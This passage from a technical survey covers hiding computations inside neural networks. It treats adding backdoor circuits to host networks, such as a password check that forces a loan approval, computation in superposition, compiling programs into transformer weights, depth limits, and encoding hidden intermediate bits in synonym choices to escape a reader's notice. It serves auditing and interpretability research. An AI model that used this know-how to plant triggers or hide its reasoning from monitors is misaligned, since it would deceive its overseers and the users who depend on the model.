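*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) proves a version with an error bound. Let f be an L-Lipschitz network that maps n numbers between 0 and 1 to a single number between 0 and 1. The circuit takes the first k binary digits of each input, nk bits in total, and outputs the bits of a binary fraction. This fraction is within L/2^k of f(x), because dropping the later digits changes each input by at most 1/2^k. An algorithm can construct the circuit in time polynomial in n, k and the number of bits in the network's description. For L = 10, 14 digits per input keep the error below 0.001. For L = 1,000, the same bound requires 20 digits, since each doubling of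 L requires one more.

Converting a circuit back into a network is easy if the inputs are bits, but these inputs are real numbers, and the first binary digit of x jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2. A ReLU network is continuous, so it can't reproduce the jump. Kalavasis and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that the circuit's outputs differ by at most ε whenever its inputs differ by at most 1/2^k. An efficient algorithm then produces a ReLU network of polynomial size whose output is within 2ε of the circuit's everywhere.

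A circuit built from an L-Lipschitz network meets this condition with ε = 3L/2^k. The round trip then has an error of at most 7L/2^k, or about 0.004 for L = 10 and k = 14 digits. A circuit that checks the last digits for a password doesn't meet the condition for any small ε, because neighbouring inputs can give opposite outputs.

### Adding a circuit to a host network

Suppose the host network reads a loan application and outputs a score a between 0 and 1. The added circuit reads the same application and outputs a bit s, which is 1 on the inputs where the seller wants to replace a with a different score b. Another subnetwork or a constant supplies b.

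The simplest arrangement puts them side by side. Each layer contains the host's neurons and the circuit's neurons, with weight 0 on every connection between the two groups. Repeat neurons stretch whichever part is shallower, and a selector joins them at the end. The selector in the table above is exact for any scores between 0 and 1, so long as s is exactly 0 or 1. For scores between −M and M, it becomes

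ReLU(a + M − 2Ms) + ReLU(b − M + 2Ms) − M.

When s = 0, the host's score is unchanged (apart from rounding on a real machine), so the added circuit can't reduce accuracy on those inputs, however large it is. Kalavasis and colleagues combine the two outputs the same way inside a Boolean circuit, using the formula (alternative output AND trigger) OR (normal output AND NOT trigger).

If the seller only wants to force an approval, b is the constant 1 and the selector reduces to an OR of the host's decision and s. If the host's last neuron is a threshold neuron, that neuron can compute the OR itself. The seller gives s a weight large enough that, when s is 1, the sum reaches the threshold whatever the other inputs are.

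Embedding a circuit can take very few extra neurons. For example, a host network with ten hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU neurons each can run the 64-bit password check from the previous section if one ReLU neuron is added to each hidden layer. The added neuron in the first hidden layer performs the check, and the other nine pass the answer on to the output.

A buyer who specified layers of 1,000 neurons would notice an extra one. But a seller who also trains the host can train it with 999 neurons per layer and use the remaining neuron in each layer for the check. This makes the host 0.1% narrower, which will usually reduce its accuracy only slightly. Adding the check to a host that is already trained is harder, because it requires finding neurons that the host can do without.

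Larger circuits need more neurons in each layer, both to compute that layer's gates and to carry forward values that later layers will use. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, make most of the Repeat neurons unnecessary. If the circuit is deeper than the host network, it has to be flattened, and the number of neurons this takes depends on the function and the type of neuron. Flattening 64-bit parity to two layers takes 65 threshold neurons, or about 9 × 10^18 neurons that act only as AND and OR gates.

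So for an embedded computation to fit in the network, as required earlier, enough consecutive layers must have enough spare width. The total number of parameters doesn't determine whether it fits. Alternatively, the host and the circuit could share neurons. Chuan Guo, Ruihan Wu and Kilian Weinberger claim in *TrojanNet* (2020) that a second network for a different task can even share all of a host's weights.

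### Computing more ANDs than there are neurons

Most of the theory of shared neurons comes from interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally. In that field, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents. A network that represents more features than it has neurons holds them in superposition. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) ask how much a network can compute with yes-or-no features held in superposition.

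Their test case is to compute the AND of every pair of m bits, of which at most s are 1. The obvious network uses one neuron ReLU(x + y − 1) per pair. Their network instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the bits, with weight 1 and bias −1. Such a neuron outputs 0 if at most one bit in its subset is on, and 1 if exactly two are. The AND of x and y can be read off by averaging the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both.

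Among 1,000 bits, there are 499,500 pairs, and at most two bits can be on at once. If each bit connects to each of 10,000 neurons with probability 1/10, about 100 neurons receive input from both bits in any given pair, x and y.

- If x and y are on, all 100 of these neurons output 1, and the average is exactly 1.
- If x and some other bit are on, only about 10 of the 100 also read the other bit, so the average is about 0.1.
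- If two unrelated bits are on, about one of the 100 reads both, and the average is about 0.01.

For nearly every random choice of connections, a cut-off at one half then gives the right answer for every pair, so ten thousand neurons can compute what would otherwise take half a million.

The method fails if too many bits are on. With twenty on, the average neuron receives input from two of them, and the readout for a pair that are both off is about 1.1. This is above the cut-off, so false ANDs would be counted as true.

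Hänni and colleagues prove that for fixed s, the number of neurons only has to grow like (log m)^8 divided by the square of the permitted error. For m = 1,000, (log m)^8 is about five million, ten times the number of pairs, so the theorem guarantees savings only for much larger m, although the construction already works at this size. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) calculates that for ANDs, setting the bias at the midpoint instead of the best value reduces the number of features a layer can tolerate from m to the fourth root of m.

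No single neuron in this network outputs the AND of x and y, so each AND has to be read out as a weighted sum of neuron outputs. *Compressed Computation* (2025) therefore describes the model as effectively two layers deep. A later layer that needs only a few of the ANDs can build these weighted sums into its own weights.

Stacking such layers is harder, because the inputs to the second layer are in superposition and carry errors. One layer can handle superposed inputs if it has about √m neurons, but over many layers the errors can grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate the AND layers with layers that shrink the error. A circuit with m gates per layer and polynomial depth L then fits into a network of depth 2L and width about m^(2/3)s², ignoring logarithmic factors. The construction assumes that at most s values are on at every stage of the circuit, and the network may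 still fail on a negligible fraction of the inputs that meet this condition. If a computation is supposed to matter on one rare input, that input could be among the failures.

### How far sharing can go

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) study a more flexible task. For any choice of q pairs of bits and an output order, there must be weights that make the network compute exactly those ANDs in that order. The inputs and outputs both stay in superposition. For inputs with at most two bits on, their construction uses about √q · log q neurons in a constant number of layers. It makes no errors, so it can be repeated to any depth.

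In the simplest version, each output is the AND of two input bits and gets its own small random set of neurons. The weights route both bits to every neuron in the set, with bias −1, so these neurons output 1 only when both bits are on. The sets overlap a little, which creates noise. Averaging over each set weakens the noise, and thresholding then removes it. This works well as long as no bit appears in more than q^(1/4) of the ANDs. Bits that appear in more need different treatment.

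The lower bound comes from the same kind of counting argument as the limit on lookup tables in the previous section. If a set of a million pairs is fixed and only the order of the outputs varies, there are 1,000,000! different functions, so the weights must be able to store about 18.5 million bits. At 16 bits per weight, this is 1.16 million weights, or one square layer of about 1,075 neurons. In general, the weights need on the order of q log q bits. With a constant number of square layers and a constant number of bits per weight, this requires at least on the order of √(q log q) neurons. Computing therefore takes exponentially more neurons than representing which of q features are on, which takes only about log q.

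Allowing some errors doesn't remove the bound. Adler and Shavit choose a large subset of the functions, any two of which differ on more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs. A network that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the inputs can then match only one function in the subset, so its weights must still identify that function. If the outputs can be arranged in any way, the bound with errors drops to the order of q bits.

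The all-pairs network is consistent with this lower bound, even though it computes about m²/2 ANDs from superposed inputs with only about √m neurons. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the bound applies to a single architecture that must be able to compute every list in a large family by changing its weights. The all-pairs network computes only one list, all pairs in the standard order, so no bits are needed to specify which list it is.

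The bound is therefore of limited use to an auditor. It caps the number of arbitrarily chosen ANDs that a layer with a given number of weights can compute, but the layer can compute far more if the ANDs follow a regular enough pattern.

There is also some disagreement about why Adler and Shavit fit more into a deep network than Hänni and colleagues do. With d neurons per layer, Adler and Shavit get close to d² outputs, while Hänni and colleagues get about d^(3/2). *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) links the higher figure to thresholding after each stage. The survey questions whether exact versus approximate readout can explain the gap alone, since any linear readout with an error below one half also becomes exact after thresholding. The results also differ in which inputs they cover and what they count as the task, so the survey seems right that the two figures don't measure quite the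 same thing.

### The price of activity

All of these constructions depend on sparse activity. Adler and Shavit extend theirs to inputs with v bits on, but the network grows by a factor of about v · 2^v times a logarithm. v · 2^v is about 10,000 for v = 10 and 21 million for v = 20. They also give a reason to think some restriction is unavoidable. If a single layer could compute q arbitrary ANDs with noticeably fewer than q/log q neurons and no limit on activity, this would refute the orthogonal vectors conjecture, a widely believed claim that no algorithm for a certain search over pairs of bit strings is much faster than trying all the pairs.

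A single AND isn't a very interesting thing to hide, so the more relevant question is how many whole circuits can share a network. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel extend the framework from logic gates to small neural networks, and conclude that the number that fits depends on their total parameter count, not their neuron count. The noise calculation for several layers turned out to be wrong. *Circuits in Superposition 2* repairs the construction and keeps the main conclusion. If the small networks have width d, the large one has width D, and at most z of the small ones are active on any input, the number that fits is at most about

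D²/(z²d²),

ignoring logarithmic factors.

For D = 10,000 and d = 10, a network can fit 1,000 circuits if each has its own neurons. If circuits share neurons, the formula allows a million with one active at a time, 10,000 with ten active, and fewer than 1,000 with 32 active, at which point sharing no longer helps. These figures are rough because the formula omits constants and logarithms.

The limit comes from noise that takes two layers to appear. Signals from the active circuits leak into the neurons of inactive ones. In the next layer, the inactive circuits' weights process the leaked signals and send the result back into the active circuits. The construction therefore assumes that an inactive circuit outputs exactly zero, even when its inputs are slightly disturbed. An experiment with only one computing layer would not reveal this noise.

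*Rotations in Superposition* tests the framework with hand-written weights for many small rotations. The framework held up where T(d/D)² was below 0.004, with T the number of circuits. Sharing only begins once T exceeds D/d, so meeting both conditions requires a network more than 250 times as wide as each circuit. Networks small enough to run on a laptop left little room for superposition, so the test supports the formula mostly in the range where it isn't needed.

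Small trained networks do share neurons between features. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports a network with fewer neurons than features that learned all 100 features about equally well. The best alternative without sharing had about 26 times the loss.

The constructions that share neurons among circuits are still far from a method for adding a circuit to an already trained network, such as a loan classifier. They set the encoding of every feature and the weights of every circuit together, but a trained network already has its own encodings, which may be unknown. Its neurons may also be active when the added circuit has to use them.

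Cryptographic checks are a poor match for the AND constructions in particular, because their intermediate bits are not sparse: on a typical input, about half of them are 1. In the small-networks framework, the check could run as a single, densely active circuit. But it has to examine every input, so it would always be one of the z active circuits and would add noise to all the others. For such a computation, it is much safer to assume a block of spare neurons beside the host.

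## Compiling programs into transformer weights

The loan classifier takes a fixed list of numbers, but a language model takes text of varying length. Most language models are transformers, which apply the same weights at every position in the text. Putting a chosen program into a transformer requires expressing it in the operations that a transformer provides, and compilers can already do this for small programs. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps before it produces a token. This limits longer programs, and extra width may not remove the limit.

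### What a transformer computes

The input is a sequence of tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. An embedding turns each token and its position into a vector. Every layer adds its output to the vector at each position, and the running total is the position's residual stream. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a type of memory that earlier layers use to pass information to later ones.

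A layer consists of attention followed by a feedforward part. Attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes a score for every pair of positions, and the softmax function converts the scores at each position into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then uses these weights to average information across positions and adds the result to the residual stream. In most language models, a position can only receive information from itself and earlier positions. The feedforward part is a small network with one hidden layer that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the probabilities for the next token.

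### A program that counts letters

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Calculations on the values at a single position correspond to the feedforward part. The operation `select` marks every pair of positions that meets a condition. For each position, `aggregate` averages values over the positions paired with it, as an attention head does, and `selector_width` counts those positions. Weiss and colleagues worked out how many layers and heads a program needs, but did not produce its weights. Lindner and colleagues wrote Tracr, a compiler that does.

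Two lines of RASP count how often each letter occurs in a text:

```
same  = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
count = selector_width(same)
```

For "hello" the result is 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. Tracr puts a marker at the start of every text and compiles these two lines into one attention head and one feedforward part.

Each letter of the alphabet has its own coordinate in the residual stream, which is 1 at positions that hold the letter and 0 elsewhere. The head's parameters give two positions a score of 100 if their letters match and 0 if they don't, and the start marker always scores 100. Softmax makes each attention weight proportional to the exponential of the score, so a letter that doesn't match gets about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ times as much attention weight as one that does. The matching letters and the marker therefore share the attention weight equally. The head outputs only the marker's share, which is 1/(1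 + w) if w letters match.

The feedforward part has to recover w = 1/x − 1 from x = 1/(1 + w). It uses a lookup table much like the staircase for x² in an earlier section. Its hidden neurons detect which possible value x is closest to, and the output weights supply the matching count w.

| Letter | Positions that share the weight | Head output | After the feedforward part |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | marker, h | 1/2 | 1 |
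| e | marker, e | 1/2 | 1 |
| l | marker, both l's | 1/3 | 2 |
| l | marker, both l's | 1/3 | 2 |
| o | marker, o | 1/2 | 1 |

For a longer program, Tracr builds a graph of the operations and computes the values each one can produce. It translates each operation into an attention head or a feedforward block, places it in a layer after the blocks that supply its inputs, and assembles the weight matrices.

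With small changes, the counting program can perform computations from earlier sections. If every position marks the positions that hold a 1, the head's output determines the number of ones, and the feedforward part can compute the parity directly from that output. A password check takes two layers. In layer 1, the feedforward part compares each letter with the password's letter at that position and sets a flag if they differ. In layer 2, a head averages the flags over the whole text, and the feedforward part outputs 1 only if the average is 0.

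### Compiled and trained transformers

The number of layers in a RASP program is only an upper bound on what the task needs. Weiss and colleagues tested how tight this bound is by training transformers of the size each program predicts, then smaller ones. Transformers with the predicted two layers learned to reverse a sequence with 99.9% accuracy, but those with one layer reached only 23.1%. For sorting, removing a layer lowered accuracy only from 99.8% to 99.0%. The smaller transformers seem to have exploited the small alphabet, since one head can count how often each token occurs and the sorted sequence follows from the counts.

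Compiled models also differ internally from trained ones. Tracr reserves separate coordinates for every variable in every layer, whereas trained models seem to pack features together. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) reports that compiled models often have more layers than they need and a much larger embedding than ordinary transformers. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their compiled models smaller by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream. A model that computes the fraction of earlier tokens equal to "x" still worked after its residual stream was compressed from 14 coordinates to 6.

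A compressed sorting program also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The compiler had encoded each token's target position using one coordinate per position, and training replaced this encoding with a single number. So even a model that starts as a known program can end up computing the same function in a different way.

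Lindner and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever compile a full language model. RASP is poorly suited to that because it cannot express components that merely raise or lower a word's probability. This limitation matters less for adding one small program to a trained model. Lindner and colleagues suggest that Tracr could be adapted to compile a replacement for part of a trained model, although they propose this as a way to test explanations of the model. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) compiles a different language, modelled on theories of human cognition.

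### The limit set by depth

RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a standard transformer can't repeat a layer as many times as an input requires. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes the language as allowing only parallelizable operations. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a theorem about this restriction in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*.

Suppose a transformer has d layers and reads n tokens, and every number it computes fits in c log n bits for some constant c. Then a circuit of threshold gates can compute the same function with polynomial size and depth

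3 + (9 + 2a)d,

where a is the depth of a circuit that adds n such numbers approximately. Neither a nor d grows with n, so the depth is constant. Complexity theorists call the class of problems with such circuits TC⁰.

The proof replaces the parts of the transformer with lookup tables. A function of c log n bits has n^c possible inputs, so a circuit of depth 3 with one AND gate for each possible input can list all its values. Each layer needs three levels of circuit to compute attention scores, three to weight the values, three for the feedforward part, and two additions over all positions, each of depth a. The embedding accounts for the remaining three levels. The proof depends on the limit on precision, because with n bits per number the tables would need 2^n rows.

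This holds for any choice of weights. Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems with polynomial-time programs lie outside TC⁰. If they are right, no such transformer can solve systems of linear equations of every size in one pass. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) still uses the TC⁰ bound, and notes that any proof that a problem lies outside TC⁰ would immediately establish a limitation of transformers.

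At least one function, the permanent of a matrix (the determinant without its minus signs), is unconditionally beyond transformers with fixed weights. In 1999 Eric Allender proved that the permanent lies outside the version of TC⁰ whose circuits follow an especially simple pattern as n grows. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) places transformers with fixed weights inside that version.

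These results restrict actual models less than they may seem to. For 100 layers, the formula gives a depth of 903 + 200a, which is fairly deep. The impossibility results also concern inputs that grow without limit, and Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that a transformer might solve the same problems easily when n is small.

For a particular program, counting layers directly is more useful. The feedforward part has one hidden layer of ReLUs, so each transformer layer can compute one level of gates from a Boolean circuit. A wide enough transformer with 100 layers can run any circuit of depth 100. A circuit of depth 10,000 would first have to be rewritten as a shallower one, and there may be no practical way to do that for some functions.

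### When the number of bits is fixed

Real models don't use more bits per number for longer texts, so the letter counter can fail on long ones. In float16, 1/2046 and 1/2047 round to the same number, so the feedforward part gets the same input for 2,045 occurrences of a letter as for 2,046.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, study transformers that round the result of every operation to a fixed number of bits. They prove that in one pass such a transformer can only solve problems in AC⁰, the class with polynomial-size, constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. Parity is not in AC⁰, as explained earlier, so no transformer with fixed depth and fixed precision can compute the parity of arbitrarily long inputs in one pass. The proof relies on no unproven assumption, but it too does not settle the case of 64-bit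 inputs.

### What written tokens add

All these bounds apply to a single pass. A language model generating text makes a new pass for every token, and each pass takes in the tokens written so far. A chain of thought consists of the intermediate tokens that the model writes before its answer.

Li and colleagues prove that with T intermediate tokens, a transformer of constant depth and constant precision can solve any problem that has circuits of size T. Its vectors need only a number of coordinates proportional to log n, where n is the input length. The model can do this by writing one token for each gate. The vector for each position encodes the type of gate to compute there and the positions of its inputs. Attention fetches the input bits and the feedforward part applies the gate.

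Given the eight-gate circuit for the parity of three bits, all equal to 1, the transformer outputs 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The fourth token is the parity of the first two input bits, and the last is the parity of all three. The corresponding circuit for 64 bits has 252 gates, so the transformer outputs 252 tokens, but it needs no more layers.

A short chain of thought doesn't help much. Li and colleagues show that with constant precision, a transformer whose chain length is proportional to log n stays within AC⁰. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that with log-precision numbers, a transformer with such a chain can compute only what a program can compute with logarithmic memory. A chain as long as the input makes the transformer more powerful on sequential problems, such as tracking the order of five objects through a long series of swaps.

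Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks. One-layer models could learn modular addition without a chain of thought. The other three tasks, composing permutations, repeatedly squaring a number and evaluating circuits, are thought to need many serial steps. Models without a chain of thought needed many layers to learn these tasks or failed altogether, but a small number of layers was enough when they used a chain of thought.

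With enough written text, a language model can simulate a general-purpose computer. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, translated a universal Turing machine into 1,857 rules, nearly all of which read two symbols and write one. An automated search found a prompt with which Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, a publicly available model, applied every rule correctly. The procedure moves a small window along a growing text, which holds the machine's memory, so the model only has to look up a rule in each pass. The researchers got the same result with untrained models, but they had to train a code that translates the machine's symbols into the model's inputs and outputs.

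### Padding and looping

A chain of thought is slow because the transformer must generate its tokens one at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) study two alternatives that add no parameters in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*. Padding adds blank tokens after the input, which gives the transformer more positions to compute on in parallel. Looping repeats a block of layers, with more repetitions for longer inputs.

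Padding the input with blank tokens lets a transformer do more computation in parallel but adds no serial steps. For example, a transformer can check every combination of three positions in a text by using one blank token per combination, which takes a million blanks for a text of 100 tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that transformers with polynomially many blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, matching the earlier upper bound. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) obtains AC⁰ for constant precision and TC⁰ for growing precision. These results still hold when the type of attention or the width changes, as long as each position has enough memory to identify individual positions.

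Repeating a transformer block adds serial steps. To check whether two points in a network are connected, a program can double the path length it covers in each round, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 points. With polynomial padding, repeating the block about (log n)^d times gives exactly TC^d, the problems solvable by polynomial-size threshold circuits whose depth grows like (log n)^d. Most complexity theorists expect TC^d to contain problems outside TC⁰ when d ≥ 1.

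The 2025 proofs assume that attention spreads its weight equally over the highest-scoring positions and gives the rest exactly zero. Softmax can approximate this for texts up to a fixed length if the highest scores are far enough above the rest, but the approximation fails for longer texts. The proofs also allow numerical precision to grow logarithmically with the length of the text.

### A transformer that evaluates Boolean expressions

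Evaluating a Boolean expression probably requires looping. Merrill and Sabharwal had already constructed a transformer that evaluates threshold circuits of limited depth in one pass, when the input includes a description of the circuit. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) evaluate expressions of any depth by repeating a single layer.

For example, the transformer evaluates the expression ((1 ∨ 0) ∧ (∼0)), where ∨ is OR, ∧ is AND and ∼ is NOT, by starting with the most deeply nested subexpressions. It finds these, here (1 ∨ 0) and (∼0), by keeping a running count of parentheses in both directions. Within each subexpression, attention adds up the tokens at the operator's position, so the position of ∨ records one OR, one 1 and one 0. The feedforward network looks up the value of that combination and writes it there, and the rest of the subexpression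 becomes blank. Both subexpressions have the value 1, which leaves (1 ∧ 1). The next pass reduces this to 1, and the process stops because no parentheses remain.

Ito and colleagues prove that each pass lowers the depth of a valid expression by one without changing its value, so an expression of depth d takes d passes. They set the attention weights and the parenthesis count by hand. They trained a small network for the lookup, though a fixed table would work just as well.

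They then trained the same architecture from random weights, using only expressions of depth 1 and 2. Besides Boolean expressions, they tried arithmetic modulo 10 and ListOps, which nests operations such as taking the maximum of a list of digits. They tested each task on 100 expressions at every depth from 3 to 30.

| Task | Parameters | Training runs that converged | Longest test expression | Accuracy, depths 3–30 | Standard looped transformers, depth 3 |
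|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 280 | 9 of 10 | 7,441 tokens | 100% | 50–61% |
| Arithmetic | 924 | 10 of 10 | 18,085 tokens | 100% | 10–23% |
| ListOps | 4,416 | 9 of 10 | 41,389 tokens | 100% | 37–43% |

The standard looped transformers in the last column were trained on the same examples and were also given the number of loops to run. Random guessing would score 50% on the Boolean task and 10% on the others, so their scores show that they learned little that carried over to deeper expressions.

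The comparison is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because the architecture already contains most of the algorithm. It counts parentheses, keeps separate parts of the expression apart and determines when to stop. Training only had to find which tokens to count, which ones to combine and what the lookup table contains. The method also needs fully parenthesized expressions and operators whose input order doesn't matter, so subtraction wouldn't work. The result does show that training can sometimes find an exact circuit evaluator, at least when the architecture already supplies most of it.

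### How much fits in one pass

A standard language model has to finish a hidden computation within one forward pass or write some of the work into the text. Attention at layer 50 can use what layer 49 computed at earlier positions, but only a written token can carry a result from the last layer back to the first. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a single token carries at most about 15 bits.

Suppose a secret computation has 1,000 levels of gates, nobody can reduce the number of levels, and 256 bits must pass from each level to the next. If each layer handles one level, a model with 100 layers has to split the computation into ten stretches and write the 256 bits into its text between them, nine times in all. This takes at least 18 tokens each time, or about 160 in total. A reader might not recognise these tokens as part of a computation, because the model could encode the bits in its choice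 between synonyms. But the bits have to be in the text, and rewording it before the model continues would probably destroy them.

A looped transformer never has to output its intermediate results as text. An auditor would have to look at the number of repetitions instead, since each one adds serial steps.

Limited depth offers little protection against a hidden trigger. The password check above takes two layers, and the lattice-based decryption algorithm from the previous section fits in a threshold network of depth 2. Limited depth may be a more serious obstacle to long hidden deliberation. Merrill and Sabharwal include planning among the problems that transformers probably can't solve exactly in one pass, although short plans could still fit.

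## Fixed networks that take their program as input

Tracr has to produce a new set of weights for every program. An ordinary computer instead keeps the same processor and stores the program in memory as data, and neural networks can work this way too. The Boolean expression evaluator in the previous section is a small example, because the expression is part of its input. Other networks with fixed weights can run any program, so we can learn very little from their weights about what they are computing at a given moment.

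### Universal machines and circuits

A Turing machine consists of a tape divided into cells, a head that sits over one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the machine looks up its current state and the symbol under the head in the table, which gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction in which the head moves. One machine might add numbers and another might sort them, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single universal machine can simulate them all. The user writes a description of another machine's table on the tape, followed by that machine's input, and the universal machine carries out the steps that machine would take. The universal machine's own table can be very small. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published a universal machine in 2009 with 15 states and two symbols, so its table has at most 30 entries.

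A circuit has no tape, so a universal circuit can only imitate circuits up to a certain size. Leslie Valiant constructed such circuits in 1976. They have extra control inputs, which can be set to make the universal circuit behave like any circuit up to that size.

Four control bits are enough to program a single gate with inputs x and y. They list the desired outputs for the input pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11. One selector (the two-neuron gate from the section on circuits) uses y to choose between the first two control bits, another uses y to choose between the last two, and a third uses x to choose between the results. The control bits 0001 give AND, and 0110 gives XOR. More selectors can make the wiring programmable too, by choosing which earlier values go to each gate.

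### A stack inside one number

A recurrent network uses its neurons' outputs as inputs for the next step, so it can run for as long as a program needs. In *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved that a recurrent network of fixed size can simulate a universal Turing machine. Their activation function σ(z) is 0 for z < 0, z for 0 ≤ z ≤ 1, and 1 for z > 1.

The difficulty is fitting an unlimited tape into a fixed number of neurons. Siegelmann and Sontag cut the tape at the head and treat the two halves as stacks, which are lists where only the top item is accessible. Moving the head takes a bit off one stack and puts it on the other. They store each stack in the output of one neuron, as a number between 0 and 1 written in base 4. The digit 1 stands for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1, and the first digit after the point is the top of the stack.

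| Operation | Formula |
|---|---|
| Push the bit I | q/4 + I/2 + 1/4 |
| Read the top bit | σ(4q − 2) |
| Pop the top bit I | 4q − 2I − 1 |
| Test whether the stack has anything in it | σ(4q) |

An empty stack is q = 0. Pushing 1, then 0, then 1 gives 3/4, 7/16 and 55/64. To read the top, the network computes 4 · 55/64 − 2 = 1.4375, which σ clips to 1. Popping that 1 gives 4 · 55/64 − 2 − 1 = 7/16, the value before the last push. The top is now σ(4 · 7/16 − 2) = 0, the second bit pushed.

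Base 4 leaves a gap that makes the top bit easy to read. If the top bit is 0, q lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and if it is 1, q is at least 3/4. In ordinary binary, 0.0111…1 and 0.1000…0 can be arbitrarily close, so no fixed continuous function could separate them.

The network also has to decide whether to pop at all. Multiplying by a control bit c would do this, but these neurons only compute weighted sums. The following formula avoids the multiplication:

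σ(σ(4q − 2I + 3c − 4) + σ(q − c)).

If c = 1, the first inner term is the popped stack and the second is 0. If c = 0, the first is 0 and the second is q, so the stack doesn't change. This is the same trick as in the ReLU selector.

The universal network has at most 1,058 neurons, and it simulates T steps of a Turing machine in about 4T steps, plus the time needed to read the input. Siegelmann and Sontag's first version, *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (1991), only bounded the number of neurons by 100,000. It also stored the tape in a unary code, which made the simulation exponentially slower. Their 1995 journal article reduced the count to 886, and Piotr Indyk reduced it to 25 the same year.

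### Why the digits must be unlimited

A stack of k bits takes up 2k binary digits of q. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant digits, so it can reliably hold a stack of only 26 bits. More generally, if N neurons have b bits each, the whole network has at most 2^(Nb) states, so it is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed amount of memory. Siegelmann and Sontag point out that the same is true of recurrent networks made of threshold neurons, because each neuron can hold only one bit.

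Noise corrupts the computation even sooner, because each pop multiplies an error in q by 4. An error of one millionth grows to more than 1/4 after nine pops, which is enough to turn a 1 into a 0. *The Dynamic Universality of Sigmoidal Neural Networks* (Kilian and Siegelmann, 1996) extended the universality result to a smooth sigmoid, but only in a model without noise.

Siegelmann and Sontag restrict the weights to rational numbers because the infinitely many digits of a real-valued weight could list the answers to a problem that no Turing machine can solve.

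Exact arithmetic also makes some questions about the network impossible to answer in general. For example, no algorithm can determine for every such network whether a given neuron ever outputs 0, because such an algorithm could also determine whether any given program ever stops, which is impossible. An algorithm does exist for networks of threshold neurons, because they have only finitely many states. But a network of 1,058 threshold neurons has up to 2^1058 states, so the algorithm could take far too long to run.

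### A stored program in a transformer's input

A transformer can keep its memory in the columns of its input instead of in the digits of one number. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) divide the input into a scratchpad, a memory and a list of instructions. The memory and instruction columns have addresses. The scratchpad holds a pointer to the current instruction, a copy of that instruction and copies of the numbers it works on. The transformer is looped, meaning its output becomes its next input.

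A single type of instruction, called SUBLEQ, is enough for a general-purpose computer. SUBLEQ a, b, c subtracts the number at address a from the number at address b and stores the result at b. If the result is zero or negative, the program jumps to instruction c. Otherwise, it continues with the next instruction. One cycle fetches the instruction at the pointer's address, copies its two numbers to the scratchpad, subtracts, writes the result back to memory and updates the pointer. Attention suits fetching because a head can give a high score to the column whose address matches the pointer. The feedforward layers can do the subtraction and the comparison.

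For example, a program can add X = 3 to Y = 5 with the help of a spare cell Z = 0.

| Cycle | Instruction | Result | Next instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SUBLEQ X, Z, 2 | Z = 0 − 3 = −3 | −3 ≤ 0, so jump to 2 |
| 2 | SUBLEQ Z, Y, 4 | Y = 5 − (−3) = 8 | 8 > 0, so continue with 3 |

A different list of instructions would make the same weights multiply or sort. The memory has a fixed number of columns, so a larger problem needs a longer input.

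*Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) proves that an ordinary 23-layer feedforward ReLU network can also run SUBLEQ programs if it is looped, so attention isn't essential. Each pass takes time on the order of n log n for an input of length n, compared with n² for the looped transformer.

### One transformer inside another's embedding

Liu and colleagues treat a whole transformer as the program. Their target class contains every attention-only transformer with L layers, H heads per layer, vectors of d_in coordinates and heads of dimension d. A universal transformer for this class has fixed attention weights and a fixed output matrix. Each target T must have an embedding matrix E, with d_in rows and m columns, such that the universal transformer computes exactly T(X) from XE for every input X of any length.

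Suppose first that there is one head. In layer l, the head multiplies the vectors by a query matrix Q_l and a key matrix K_l to compute its scores, and by a third matrix M_l to compute what it passes on. With three layers, the target's output is

A₃A₂A₁ X M₁M₂M₃,

where X has one row for each token and the A's contain the attention weights. The A's mix positions and the M's mix coordinates, so the two kinds of product can be calculated separately. The only nonlinear step is the softmax that produces the A's.

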